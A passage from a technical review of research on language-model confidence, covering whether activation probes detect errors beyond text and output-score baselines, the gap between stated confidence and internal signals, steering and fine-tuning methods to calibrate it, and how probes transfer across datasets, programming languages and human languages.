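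Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores, but they tested only synthetic tasks in English and models with at most 8 billion parameters. A misplaced threshold also can't explain the advantage Gekhman and colleagues found for probes, because that group's measure depends only on ranking.

### When the model writes its own answer

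Yes/no tasks leave few clues in the answer, but most probing studies let the model write freely. When Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. For the 4B model under strict grading, these features had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. Combining the two didn't help. Many errors were visible in the text because the models often wrote fragments or half of a conclusion.

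The grading also mattered, because the researchers first marked answers by matching keywords, which made correctness depend partly on wording. Under that grading, the probe scored 0.856 and the visible features scored 0.870. Two language models then graded the answers more carefully, and the share marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. Four simple measures of difficulty did better on new kinds of argument than probes that read the activations before the model had written anything. Di Cicco's check on prompt length for coding tasks covers only one of these clues. The activations may contain more than such clues, but this kind of test can't show that they do.

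Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked how much activations add to a baseline classifier that already uses the prompt, the answer, its format, the token scores and the agreement between samples. They used two cybersecurity tasks. In one, models had to give the catalogue code for a software weakness or type of attack, and an answer counted as an error if it contained a code that didn't exist. The other was multiple choice.

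| Model and task | AUROC, other evidence | AUROC, activations | AUROC, both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, catalogue codes | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, catalogue codes | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

The activations added almost nothing on the catalogue task, so an AUROC of 0.944 is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. For Qwen, a classifier using the code alone reached 0.983. The same codes could appear in the training and test data, so a classifier could learn which ones were fake.

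Activations added more to the text baseline in multiple choice. Part of Llama's gain arose because the baseline included the option Llama chose but not the explanation it wrote. When the baseline included the whole response, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. The baseline relied mainly on word and letter patterns, so a stronger text baseline might have reduced the gain further.

### Two answers to the same question

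Like Xi and colleagues, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same question, but in their paper, *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, the answers were computer programs. They mainly studied diffusion language models, which revise a partly blank text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right.

In one of these models, a probe separated working from failing programs for the same problem with an AUROC of 0.842. The best score based on the model's output probabilities reached 0.838, and in a conventional coding model the output probabilities did slightly better than the probe. The first comparison covers only 19 problems, so these small differences mean little. The probe could also detect small changes that break a program, such as replacing "<" with "<=", with lower AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69 on two sets of problems, so it was not just recognising messy code.

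A probe that separates right from wrong answers to the same question may be detecting whether the model accepts them rather than whether they are correct. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) asked the model whether it believed each answer in pairs of right and wrong answers to maths and film questions. The test used right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed.

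Lu built a simple probe from the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers, without using the model's judgements. The probe was trained on one subject and tested on the other, in both directions, for four models. In all eight tests, it tended to score wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers the model rejected, with an AUROC for this reversed order of 0.57 to 0.87. This suggests that the activations contain something about the model's own view, but that view is of little help when the model is confidently wrong. The tests deliberately selected cases where the model's judgement conflicted with the correct answer, and a probe trained in another way might handle them better.

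### Looped models and the first 48 tokens

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) combined several of these controls. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. The one Kirin studied has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times. It was tested on logic questions with the answers True, False or Unknown. The probe read the activations for the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test left out responses that a text filter had flagged as already stating an answer.

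In the first experiment, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. In the second, with 1,164 new questions, Kirin added six facts about each question to the baseline, including the number of steps in its proof, and the baseline scored 0.681, almost the same as the probe's 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.006 to 0.109. The baseline was demanding because one of the six facts was the correct option, which nobody would know for a new question.

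Question difficulty didn't fully explain the probe's results. When Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, while the baseline did so in 52%. But a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did so in 72%, so the information was also in the text.

The probe seems to have been detecting a tendency to rush. Across a larger group of 237 pairs, it was right 76% of the time when the incorrect response stated its answer earlier than the correct response did, but only 52% otherwise. Kirin made this check after seeing the main results. Results on grade-school maths and on a related model were too uncertain to show whether the effect exists there.

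### What a probe has to beat

A probe counts as evidence of self-knowledge only if it beats a strong text classifier that is trained on the same graded answers and also given measures of difficulty. A probe that scores answers should also separate right from wrong answers to the same question. A probe that uses only the question should beat a probe trained on another model's activations. To show that the knowledge is hidden, a probe must also beat the model's own output scores after they have been adjusted on the same graded answers.

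None of these studies meets all of these conditions. Kazei's probe on Llama 3.2 3B beats the text and difficulty baselines by a large margin, but those baselines don't include output probabilities. Li, Ma and Wang found smaller gains on multiple-choice questions, but those gains remain when the baseline includes both text and output scores. These results suggest that activations sometimes contain extra information about correctness, but usually much less than a probe's AUROC implies.

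A model may still have self-knowledge even if a probe fails these tests. Its uncertainty can affect both its activations and its wording, so a text classifier may detect the same uncertainty as the probe. If output scores match the probe, the model may well have the information, and people can get it without a probe.

Someone who only wants to catch errors doesn't need to know whether a probe detects self-knowledge. On logic questions, Kirin used a probe that read the finished reasoning to choose which 70% of answers to accept. Of these, 92.6% were correct, compared with 88.4% when it chose using features such as length and token probabilities. A probe that mainly detects hard questions can help decide which questions to send to a person or a stronger model, but it can't help choose among several answers to the same question.

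## Why stated confidence departs from internal signals

A model's activations sometimes hold evidence about its errors that doesn't appear in its text. Several researchers think stated confidence is so poor because this evidence isn't carried through to the number the model writes. If they are right, the model only needs a better link between what it has computed and what it states, without having to learn when it is wrong.

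*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports an extreme case in which six of seven models stated at least 95% confidence in more than 87% of their readable replies, although they carried information about individual questions that they could have used to vary the number. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes could detect that a model was working from corrupted input, but its stated confidence mostly reflected whether the output looked plausible.

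A model can also contain information without using it. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Chen, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features. Some features differed between right and wrong answers, but suppressing most of these left accuracy almost unchanged. Suppressing features linked only to uncertainty severely reduced accuracy. A probe could pick up both kinds, though the first seems to play little part in producing the answer.

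### One direction for accuracy and another for confidence

The most detailed case for a lost signal comes from Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on maths, exam questions, trivia and common misconceptions, using three prompts:

- **Solve only:** answer the question, with no mention of confidence.
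- **Rate only:** rate from 0 to 100 how confident you are that you can answer correctly, without answering.
- **Rate and solve:** give the rating first, then work through the problem.

They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. To find a direction for accuracy, they sampled 50 answers to each question and calculated the success rate. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, to predict the success rate from the solve-only activations. The probe's weight vector gives the accuracy direction in activation space. They found a direction for stated confidence in the same way, by predicting the model's ratings from the rate-only activations.

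Both probes worked. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, which has had no instruction tuning, the best accuracy probe explained 55% of the variance in success rates on new questions. The best confidence probe explained 85% of the variance in ratings. Miao and Ungar then compared the two weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, by their cosine similarity:

cosine = (w₁ · w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The cosine here stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it will state, and that it fails to use the first representation when it states its confidence.

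### What a cosine near zero can prove

Each of Qwen's activation vectors has 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space this large are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.02 in magnitude. The two probes' weights are therefore almost as unrelated as random directions.

The probes could still be using the same information, because the cosine between their weight vectors doesn't account for how the activations vary together. Suppose two numbers in an activation vector always rise and fall together. If one probe reads only the first and the other only the second, their weight vectors are at right angles, but their predictions match perfectly.

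The result also depends on how researchers find the directions. In another experiment on the same model, Miao and Ungar found one direction by subtracting the average activations for low-accuracy questions from those for high-accuracy questions, and a second by doing the same for low and high ratings. With the rate-only prompt, the cosine similarity between the two directions reached 0.26 at layer 21.

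Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this problem and ran a stronger test. They found ten directions in the activations that predicted accuracy and removed them all, after which no linear probe could predict accuracy. The confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance. When they removed ten confidence directions instead, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. This test handles the example of the two matching numbers, because it would remove both.

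The confidence and accuracy directions overlapped partly. Their best-matching combinations had correlations of 0.23 to 0.36 in most layers and 0.40 in one. Even so, most of what predicts these models' ratings seems to have little to do with what predicts their accuracy. One would expect this of any model whose ratings barely track its accuracy, whatever the reason. The angles therefore don't show where in the model the evidence about accuracy is lost, or whether it was ever used in producing the rating.

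### When the model rates and solves together

The relationship reversed with the rate-and-solve prompt. The cosine between the average-difference directions was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15. Activations typical of high confidence therefore pointed away from those typical of high accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect". They suggest that the model treats signs of effort as signs of engagement rather than difficulty, which would inflate its confidence on the hardest questions.

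The experiment doesn't fully support the name. The model has to give its rating before its solution, and the activations come from before it has written either, so no written reasoning could have contaminated them. The effect must come from the request to do both tasks, so it doesn't contradict Fang and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning usually improved models' calibration. The change from +0.26 to −0.63 is also between the most extreme values from two different layers, so the change within any one layer could be smaller.

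### Steering the stated number

Miao and Ungar next tested whether they could control the rating. They gave the model each question with 11 versions of the rate-only prompt, most of which included a note encouraging caution or boldness. In one, they told the model to assume it was probably wrong unless the problem was trivially simple. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for ratings below 25% from those for ratings above 75%. They averaged these differences over all the questions to get a steering vector, which they added to the activations while the model wrote its rating.

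These are the average ratings on maths problems at different steering strengths:

| Model | Strength −0.75 | No steering | Strength +0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 23.1% | 64.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 45.3% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.3% | 66.0% | 92.5% |

Qwen was harder to steer on some other questions, such as common misconceptions, where its average rating moved only between 52.6% and 64.1%. Vectors from the base models also worked on the instruction-tuned versions, where they could lower Llama's average from 87.8% to 11.4%.

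The vector comes from comparing the same questions under different instructions, so the difficulty of the question cancels out. It captures how the model responds to instructions to be cautious or bold. It therefore works well for raising or lowering the rating, but by design it contains almost no information about which questions the model will get wrong.

### The two-stage correction

One steering strength can't calibrate every question, because some ratings are too high and others too low. Miao and Ungar therefore used the accuracy probe to choose a strength for each question:

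1. The probe reads the activations for the solve-only prompt and predicts the model's success rate. A correction fitted on graded validation questions adjusts the prediction.
2. On the validation questions, the researchers try steering strengths from −2 to 2 and record the average rating at each.
3. For a new question, software looks up the strength that produces the predicted success rate on average.
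4. The model rates the question 50 times with that steering, and the average becomes its stated confidence. It solves the problem in a separate run without steering.

Suppose the probe predicts 35% for a maths problem. Llama's average rating was 37.4% at a strength of −0.25 and 29.3% at −0.5, so the software would set the strength to about −0.3.

On maths, the method greatly improved calibration in all three models. The table also includes SteerConf, an earlier method that combines the ratings from cautious and confident prompts:

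| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, SteerConf | ECE, two-stage steering | Brier score, unsteered | Brier score, two-stage steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.035 |

ECE fell by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6, although the paper describes the improvement as four- to sevenfold. The Brier scores look very low because Miao and Ungar compared the average rating with the success rate over 50 solutions, not with whether a single answer was right. A perfect forecast of a 50% success rate scores 0 under their method but 0.25 under the usual method, so these scores aren't comparable with the others in this report.

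The researchers also didn't compare steering with two simple alternatives, using the same graded questions to relabel the unsteered ratings or showing the probe's prediction directly. Steering only makes the model repeat that prediction, so it adds no information about correctness, and it takes 50 extra runs per question. The results show that the activations contain a usable forecast before the model answers, but not that the model has a broken link between this forecast and its rating, because the researchers supplied the link themselves.

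### Whether this conflicts with evidence of a real evaluation

Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence draws on an evaluation that a model forms just after its answer. This seems to conflict with Miao and Ungar's claim that accuracy and stated confidence are almost separate, but the two groups gave their models different tasks. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B rate an answer that was already in the prompt, while Miao and Ungar had smaller models rate their chance of success before they had an answer to evaluate.

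Both results could also hold for the same task. A model can base its rating on a real evaluation and still be wrong, because an answer can seem to fit the question without being correct. The direction that best predicts accuracy could then differ from the direction of the evaluation the model uses. Kumaran and colleagues fitted probes for correctness and for stated confidence to the same 3,000 trivia trials, at the same tokens. Repeating the removal test on those probes would test the two accounts against each other much more directly than comparing one paper's cosine with the other's patching results.

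*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* compared the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Miao and Ungar studied, with its uncertainty between answer options, measured in a separate run. The two agreed more than chance would predict even before instruction tuning, and agreed better after fine-tuning. Stated confidence can therefore be related to the model's uncertainty even when the cosine is small.

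A model may evaluate its answer reasonably well and then inflate the result. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) examined how two three-billion-parameter models turn an existing answer into a confidence rating, and traced inflated ratings to particular internal components. The study measured how much the models favoured high-confidence tokens over low-confidence ones just before they wrote the rating. Changes in this preference correlated with changes in the rating at 0.82 and 0.73, so the inflation was present before the software picked a token.

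Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, offers a different explanation, that stated confidence may mainly reflect how committed the model is to giving its answer. If so, repairing the link between internal signals and stated confidence won't be enough. Developers would have to train the model to report a different quantity, the likelihood that its answer is correct.

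### Fine-tuning towards a probe

In *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), Cacioli tried to train models to state confidence that reflects their internal signals. The study covered eight models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their stated confidence averaged about 95% to 99%, while probes on seven of them separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88. Cacioli used the probes' scores as confidence targets and fine-tuned the models with LoRA.

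In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. Figures above 100% mean the trained model ranked answers better than the probe it learned from. On grade-school maths, the probabilities of the confidence tokens had an average AUROC of 0.862 over ten training runs, also higher than the probe's. After a further correction to the scores, ECE was 0.042.

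The method worked less well on larger models. At 70 billion parameters, it needed a second stage of training and closed only 66% of the gap to the probe. Even this result relied on the confidence tokens' probabilities, which a person reading the reply can't see. The probe for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was itself an outlier, and a model trained to match a poor probe learns poor confidence estimates.

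Cacioli also swapped activations at the confidence token between the original and fine-tuned models. This transferred about 90% of the effect in either direction, while the same swap in the middle of the question had no effect. So the training seems to have changed what reaches that token, as the lost-signal account predicts. It wasn't perfectly selective, though, because 17% of the answers changed too.

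The probe-based training of Xi and colleagues, covered earlier, also edits the confidence stated in a model's reasoning. In one example, Qwen3-14B answered that York was the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with a stated confidence of about 85%. The probe's estimate for that answer was 66.5%, so the researchers changed both the number in the reasoning and the final number to 66. The correct answer is Glasgow, so 66% was still too high, but it was an improvement on 85%.

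Xi and colleagues' method edits both the confidence level stated in the reasoning and the final number, which kept the two consistent. About 22% of replies mentioned a confidence level in the reasoning. In 28% of these replies, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points with ConfTuner, which trains only the final number, compared with 0.1% for Xi and colleagues' method. Someone who reads the reasoning to check a model's honesty would find the ConfTuner version confusing, even though its final number is well calibrated.

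### Training towards token probabilities

Token probabilities are available without the graded answers needed to train a probe. In *Direct Confidence Alignment*, Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025) used them as the target for stated confidence, regardless of whether the answers were correct. Suppose a model picks option B and states 95% confidence, but gave the token "B" a probability of 62%. The researchers copy the reply and change 95% to 62%. They then use direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies, to make the edited reply more likely than the original.

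They tested three instruction-tuned models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. These are the averages:

| Model | Gap between stated confidence and token probability, before | After | Rank correlation, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 points | 5.0 points | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.0 points | 48.9 points | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.7 points | 44.0 points | 0.28 | 0.23 |

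The method achieved its aim only in Gemma. In Mistral, the gap between the two kinds of confidence more than doubled. Even in Gemma, both were mostly between 90% and 100% before training, and the researchers warn that training may simply have pushed the stated numbers further into that range.

The training method may be part of the problem. Each pair trains the model to prefer one number to another, but doesn't reward it for getting close. If the preferred number is usually lower, the model could learn to write numbers that are too low. The results for Llama fit this explanation, since the gaps became more uniform as they grew, but the experiment doesn't test it.

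Training also changed the answers. Mistral's accuracy on common misconceptions fell from 32.8% to 21.0%, while Llama's accuracy rose on all four sets. The researchers didn't measure whether training made stated confidence match correctness better. They acknowledge that the method is most useful when token probabilities are better calibrated than stated confidence, which often isn't true of instruction-tuned models.

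### Changing attention heads when a probe detects an error

In *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to lower confidence only in answers that were probably wrong. Their models answered a maths problem and were then asked whether they were confident, "yes" or "no". Qwen3-4B said yes 97.5% of the time.

The method acts on the fixed text between the answer and the yes or no. A probe at a middle layer estimates the probability p that a confident answer is wrong. If p is at least 0.5, the software rescales the output of attention heads in the next four layers. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head's output is multiplied by:

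1 + (g − 1) × p

Here g is a number learned for each head. A head with g = 0.2 keeps 28% of its output when p is 0.9. If p is below 0.5, the head's output doesn't change. Training pushes wrong answers towards "no", penalises large drops in confidence on right answers, and keeps g near 1 for heads that don't help.

The researchers tried the method at the last token before the yes or no, and at the five tokens before that:

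| Model and position | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers changed from yes to no | Right answers changed from yes to no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, no change | 0.219 | 0.665 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B, last token | 0.117 | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, five earlier tokens | 0.092 | 0.911 | 63.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, no change | 0.263 | 0.768 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B, last token | 0.169 | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |
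| Gemma 3 4B, five earlier tokens | 0.236 | 0.821 | 9.5% | 0.7% |

The damage to right answers is easy to underestimate from percentages alone, because right answers can greatly outnumber wrong ones. Suppose Qwen says yes to 100 answers, of which 78 are right. At the last token, the method would correct about 18 of the 22 wrong ones but also withdraw confidence from about 8 right ones. At the five earlier tokens, it would correct about 14 wrong ones and withdraw confidence from about 4 right ones.

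The selective rescaling does more than adding one fixed steering vector at the probe's layer, which changed almost no answers. But the probe's score sets the size of every change, so the method feeds evidence of error into the later layers from outside. As with two-stage steering, software could instead change "yes" to "no" whenever the probe's score is high, but the paper's comparisons don't include this. Gemma's AUROC of 0.768 before any change also suggests that some of the evidence had already reached its output scores, and a better threshold on those scores might recover it.

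The method worked less well in Gemma, where the probe was also weaker. The researchers tested it only on maths with a yes-or-no rating, and had to choose the layers and tokens separately for each model.

### Internal targets and outcome targets

All these methods need a target for stated confidence. Training a model to report its internal estimate makes it more honest, but makes its stated confidence more accurate only if that estimate is good. In the earlier example of obscure historical dates, stating 90% confidence would match the agreement among the model's samples but overstate its 60% success rate.

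Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, built this conflict into their target. They argue that a model which gives the same wrong answer ten times believes it, while one which gives ten different wrong answers is confused, and that their stated confidence should differ. When none of N sampled answers is right, their target is:

Target = 0.25 × (1 − share of "I don't know" replies) × (1 − H / log N)

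H is the entropy of the wrong answers, as in the semantic entropy formula. A model that gives ten identical wrong answers gets a target of 25%, and one that gives ten different wrong answers gets 0%. Neither model answered correctly, so the first can only have a higher target for the sake of honesty.

When at least one answer is right, the target is the success rate plus a bonus that grows as the remaining answers become more scattered. Reinforcement learning towards these targets produced better calibration than training on success rates alone, so a more accurate target doesn't always train a more accurate model. On the two familiar question sets, average ECE was 0.078 rather than 0.148 for Mistral 7B, and 0.075 rather than 0.102 for Llama 3 8B.

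Xi and colleagues found the same thing in a more careful comparison. They trained copies of one model in the same way and changed only the target:

| Target for Qwen3-14B | ECE, trivia | AUROC, trivia | ECE, exam questions | AUROC, exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.085 | 0.729 |
| Success rate | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.109 | 0.783 |
| Agreement | 0.063 | 0.876 | – | – |
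| Average probe score for the question | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.023 | 0.856 |

On the exam questions, the sampled success rate was much closer to the model's true accuracy than the probe's score was, with a typical error of 0.066 against 0.255. Yet training on the success rate produced a worse model than training on the probe's score. Xi and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can learn only from information that is in its activations. The probe's score depends entirely on the activations, so the model can learn to reproduce it. Success rates also vary for reasons that the activations don't capture, and the model can only memorise those differences question by question.

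This result isn't evidence for purely internal targets, because the probe was trained on graded answers. Targets based on token probabilities or agreement need no answer key, but training on them can reward a model for stating its errors confidently.

Training a model on whether its answers were correct doesn't guarantee that its confidence will track correctness. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict whether they would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence followed their accuracy. On less similar questions, it followed how strongly they favoured one answer, whether or not that answer was right.

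## What survives a change of subject or task

People need confidence scores most for questions that nobody has graded. But probes and fine-tuned models learn from graded answers, so people usually have to train them on one set of questions and use them on another. A hospital might train a probe on medical exam questions, which come with answers, and then use it on doctors' questions about real patients. Prompting doesn't require this training, but its results still vary between subjects.

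### Five levels of distance

Studies of how well probes work under distribution shift have reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they tested different kinds of shift. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) surveyed recent papers and found that no two used the same combination of test sets. Just over half tested only one kind of shift, and 46% left out a strong baseline that needs no training. The researchers therefore built a common test, ProbeDrift, and trained more than 2,000 probes with it.

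Each probe normally learned from 1,800 examples. What changed was where the examples came from:

1. The same dataset as the test questions.
2. A mix of other datasets, some with the same task and some with a different one.
3. One other dataset with the same task.
4. Several datasets with a different task, such as summarising news articles when the test is answering questions.
5. One dataset with a different task.

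ProbeDrift scores probes by their prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. Imagine throwing away a model's answers one at a time, least confident first, and recording the average quality of the answers that remain at each step. PRR compares the average of those records with what a random order and a perfect order would give:

PRR = (average for this score − average for a random order) / (average for a perfect order − average for a random order)

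Suppose a model gives four answers which, from least to most confident, are wrong, right, wrong and right. If we drop the least confident answer each time, the share of right answers goes from 50% to 67%, 50% and then 100%, for an average of 66.7%. A random order would average 50% and a perfect one 79.2%, so the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is 16.7/29.2, or 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. PRR measures only ranking, so these results don't show whether a probe stays calibrated.

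The main probe was a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, which read activations averaged over the response. The baseline was sequence probability, the probability that the model assigns to its whole answer. These are the PRRs for Llama 3.1 8B, on three datasets with answers of about two words and three with answers of about 38:

| Training data | Middle-layer probe, short answers | Final-layer probe, short answers | Sequence probability, short answers | Middle-layer probe, long answers |
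| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Mix of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.04 |

On short answers, training gave the middle-layer probe a lead of only 0.06 on familiar questions, and its score fell by 0.17 to 0.37 when the dataset changed. In Gemma 2 9B, sequence probability (0.64) beat this probe (0.58) even on familiar questions. Stacey and colleagues tested eleven probes and hybrids, and on short answers only one beat sequence probability after a shift, by 0.02 in one model at the mildest level of shift.

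The scores don't fall steadily down the table. The middle-layer probe did slightly worse after training on one dataset with the right task than after training on several datasets with the wrong task, so variety in the training data may matter as much as similarity. However, each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows mean little. When the researchers repeated the fourth level five times on a smaller version of the test, the average was 0.22, compared with 0.30 for the original run.

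### What helps a probe transfer

Some choices about how to build a probe hardly matter on familiar questions but matter a lot on unfamiliar ones. Averaged over both models, middle-layer probes scored 0.58 and final-layer probes 0.52 when the training and test data matched, but 0.25 and −0.05 after training on a different task. Probes that averaged over the response tokens scored 0.58 on familiar questions and those that read only the last token scored 0.57, but after a change of task they scored 0.25 and 0.09. Orgad and colleagues got their best results by reading the answer token, an option ProbeDrift doesn't include. More complicated probes didn't transfer better, and four times as much training data barely helped after a change of task.

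On long answers, the scores depend heavily on the grader. The table uses AlignScore, an automatic grader that estimates how consistent a response is with a reference answer. Stacey and colleagues also trained probes on grades from GPT-5, using medical research questions as the long-answer test. When GPT-5 also graded the test, the probes scored 0.69 on familiar questions, 0.31 after training on a mix of other datasets and 0.46 after training on a different task. When AlignScore graded the test instead, the same probes scored −0.08, −0.11 and 0.13.

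The near-chance results for long answers therefore partly reflect problems with the grades. AlignScore gave low marks to responses that said only "yes" or "no", so a probe trained on its grades could have learned to detect short responses instead of errors. Neither grader is a reliable standard for answers this long, so it is unclear how well the probes transfer.

Another remedy is to stop using the probe when a question looks unfamiliar. The researchers' method, Hybrid Back-Off, measures how far an answer's activations are from those in the training data. It gives the probe and sequence probability equal weight for the closest answers. The probe's weight shrinks with distance and reaches zero for any answer farther out than the typical training example. On short answers from Llama, this scored 0.66 on familiar questions, 0.61 at the second level and 0.57 at the other three, where it relied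 on sequence probability alone. It can't help with long answers, because sequence probability is no better than chance there.

Activations can still carry information about correctness when a probe fails to transfer. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still worked when trained and tested on the same dataset. They also reduced the activations to the two dimensions that best predicted answer quality in the training data. On the medical questions, predictions from these dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.35 with answer quality when the training data was also medical. With other training data, it was −0.07 or −0.09. They conclude that the relationship between activations and correctness changes from one dataset to another. This would probably happen if probes partly learn which topics or answer styles go with errors, since those differ between datasets.

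### New programming languages and new benchmarks

Programming allows a cleaner test, because researchers can change the language and keep the same pool of problems. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models write programs in Python, C++ and Java, then answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each program was correct. They trained probes in one language and tested them in another, on problems left out of training in every language. One set of probes predicted whether the program would pass its tests, and another predicted whether the model's answer was right. The baseline for the first set was the probability the model gave to "Yes", and the baseline for the second was the probability it gave to the answer it chose.

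| Prediction and model | Output probability, same language | Output probability, new language | Probe, same language | Probe, new language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Program, gpt-oss-20b | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| Verdict, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Verdict, gpt-oss-20b | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.774 | 0.668 |

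The probes lost between 0.09 and 0.17 in AUROC, while output probability barely changed. Unlike in ProbeDrift, the probes still did at least as well as the baseline, although their remaining leads at predicting program correctness were not statistically significant. For gpt-oss's verdicts, output probability was stable because it was close to chance from the start, so its stability there was not an advantage.

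Much of what the probes detected was the difficulty of the problem. When Campos and colleagues compared passing and failing programs for the same problem in a new language, every method had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.64. For Qwen in a familiar language, a probe that read the prompt before the model wrote any code did as well as one that read the finished program (0.891 against 0.886).

One kind of probe transferred better for Qwen's verdicts. The researchers searched for a six-dimensional part of the activations that controls the verdict, so that copying it from one run into another makes the second run give the first run's answer. The score of a probe restricted to this part fell only from 0.758 to 0.728 in a new language, and probes restricted to random six-dimensional parts did much worse. In gpt-oss, though, the restricted probe did slightly worse than the ordinary one, so a signal that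 controls a verdict may not show whether the verdict is right.

Campos and colleagues also tested whether probes transfer between LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithm puzzles, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. A probe trained on LiveCodeBench to predict whether Qwen's programs would pass scored 0.844 on that benchmark and 0.656 on BigCodeBench. Most of the drop came from BigCodeBench being harder to predict, because a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself scored only 0.688. Training on the other benchmark accounted for only about 0.03 of the drop.

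In the other direction, from BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench, changing benchmarks did lower the probe's score. A probe trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.697 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.844 for a probe trained on LiveCodeBench and 0.815 for output probability. For Qwen's verdicts, a probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.480 on BigCodeBench, slightly worse than guessing, while a probe trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.639.

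### From one human language to another

A similar comparison shows what happens when the questions change language. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a linear probe on Qwen3 8B's answers to French questions and tested it on translations of such questions into five other languages. They compared it with probes trained in each of those languages. On short factual questions, the results were:

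| Language | Model's accuracy | AUROC, French probe | Difference from a probe trained in that language | ECE, French probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 18% | 0.82 | – | 0.12 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | +0.01 | 0.16 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | −0.08 | 0.22 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | −0.23 | 0.16 |

Across all pairs of languages, ranking tended to get worse as the languages became less alike, although Russian was an exception. Calibration depended more on how much the model's accuracy differed between the two languages. A probe learns roughly how often the model is right in the language it was trained on, so its estimates are off in languages where the model is much more or less accurate.

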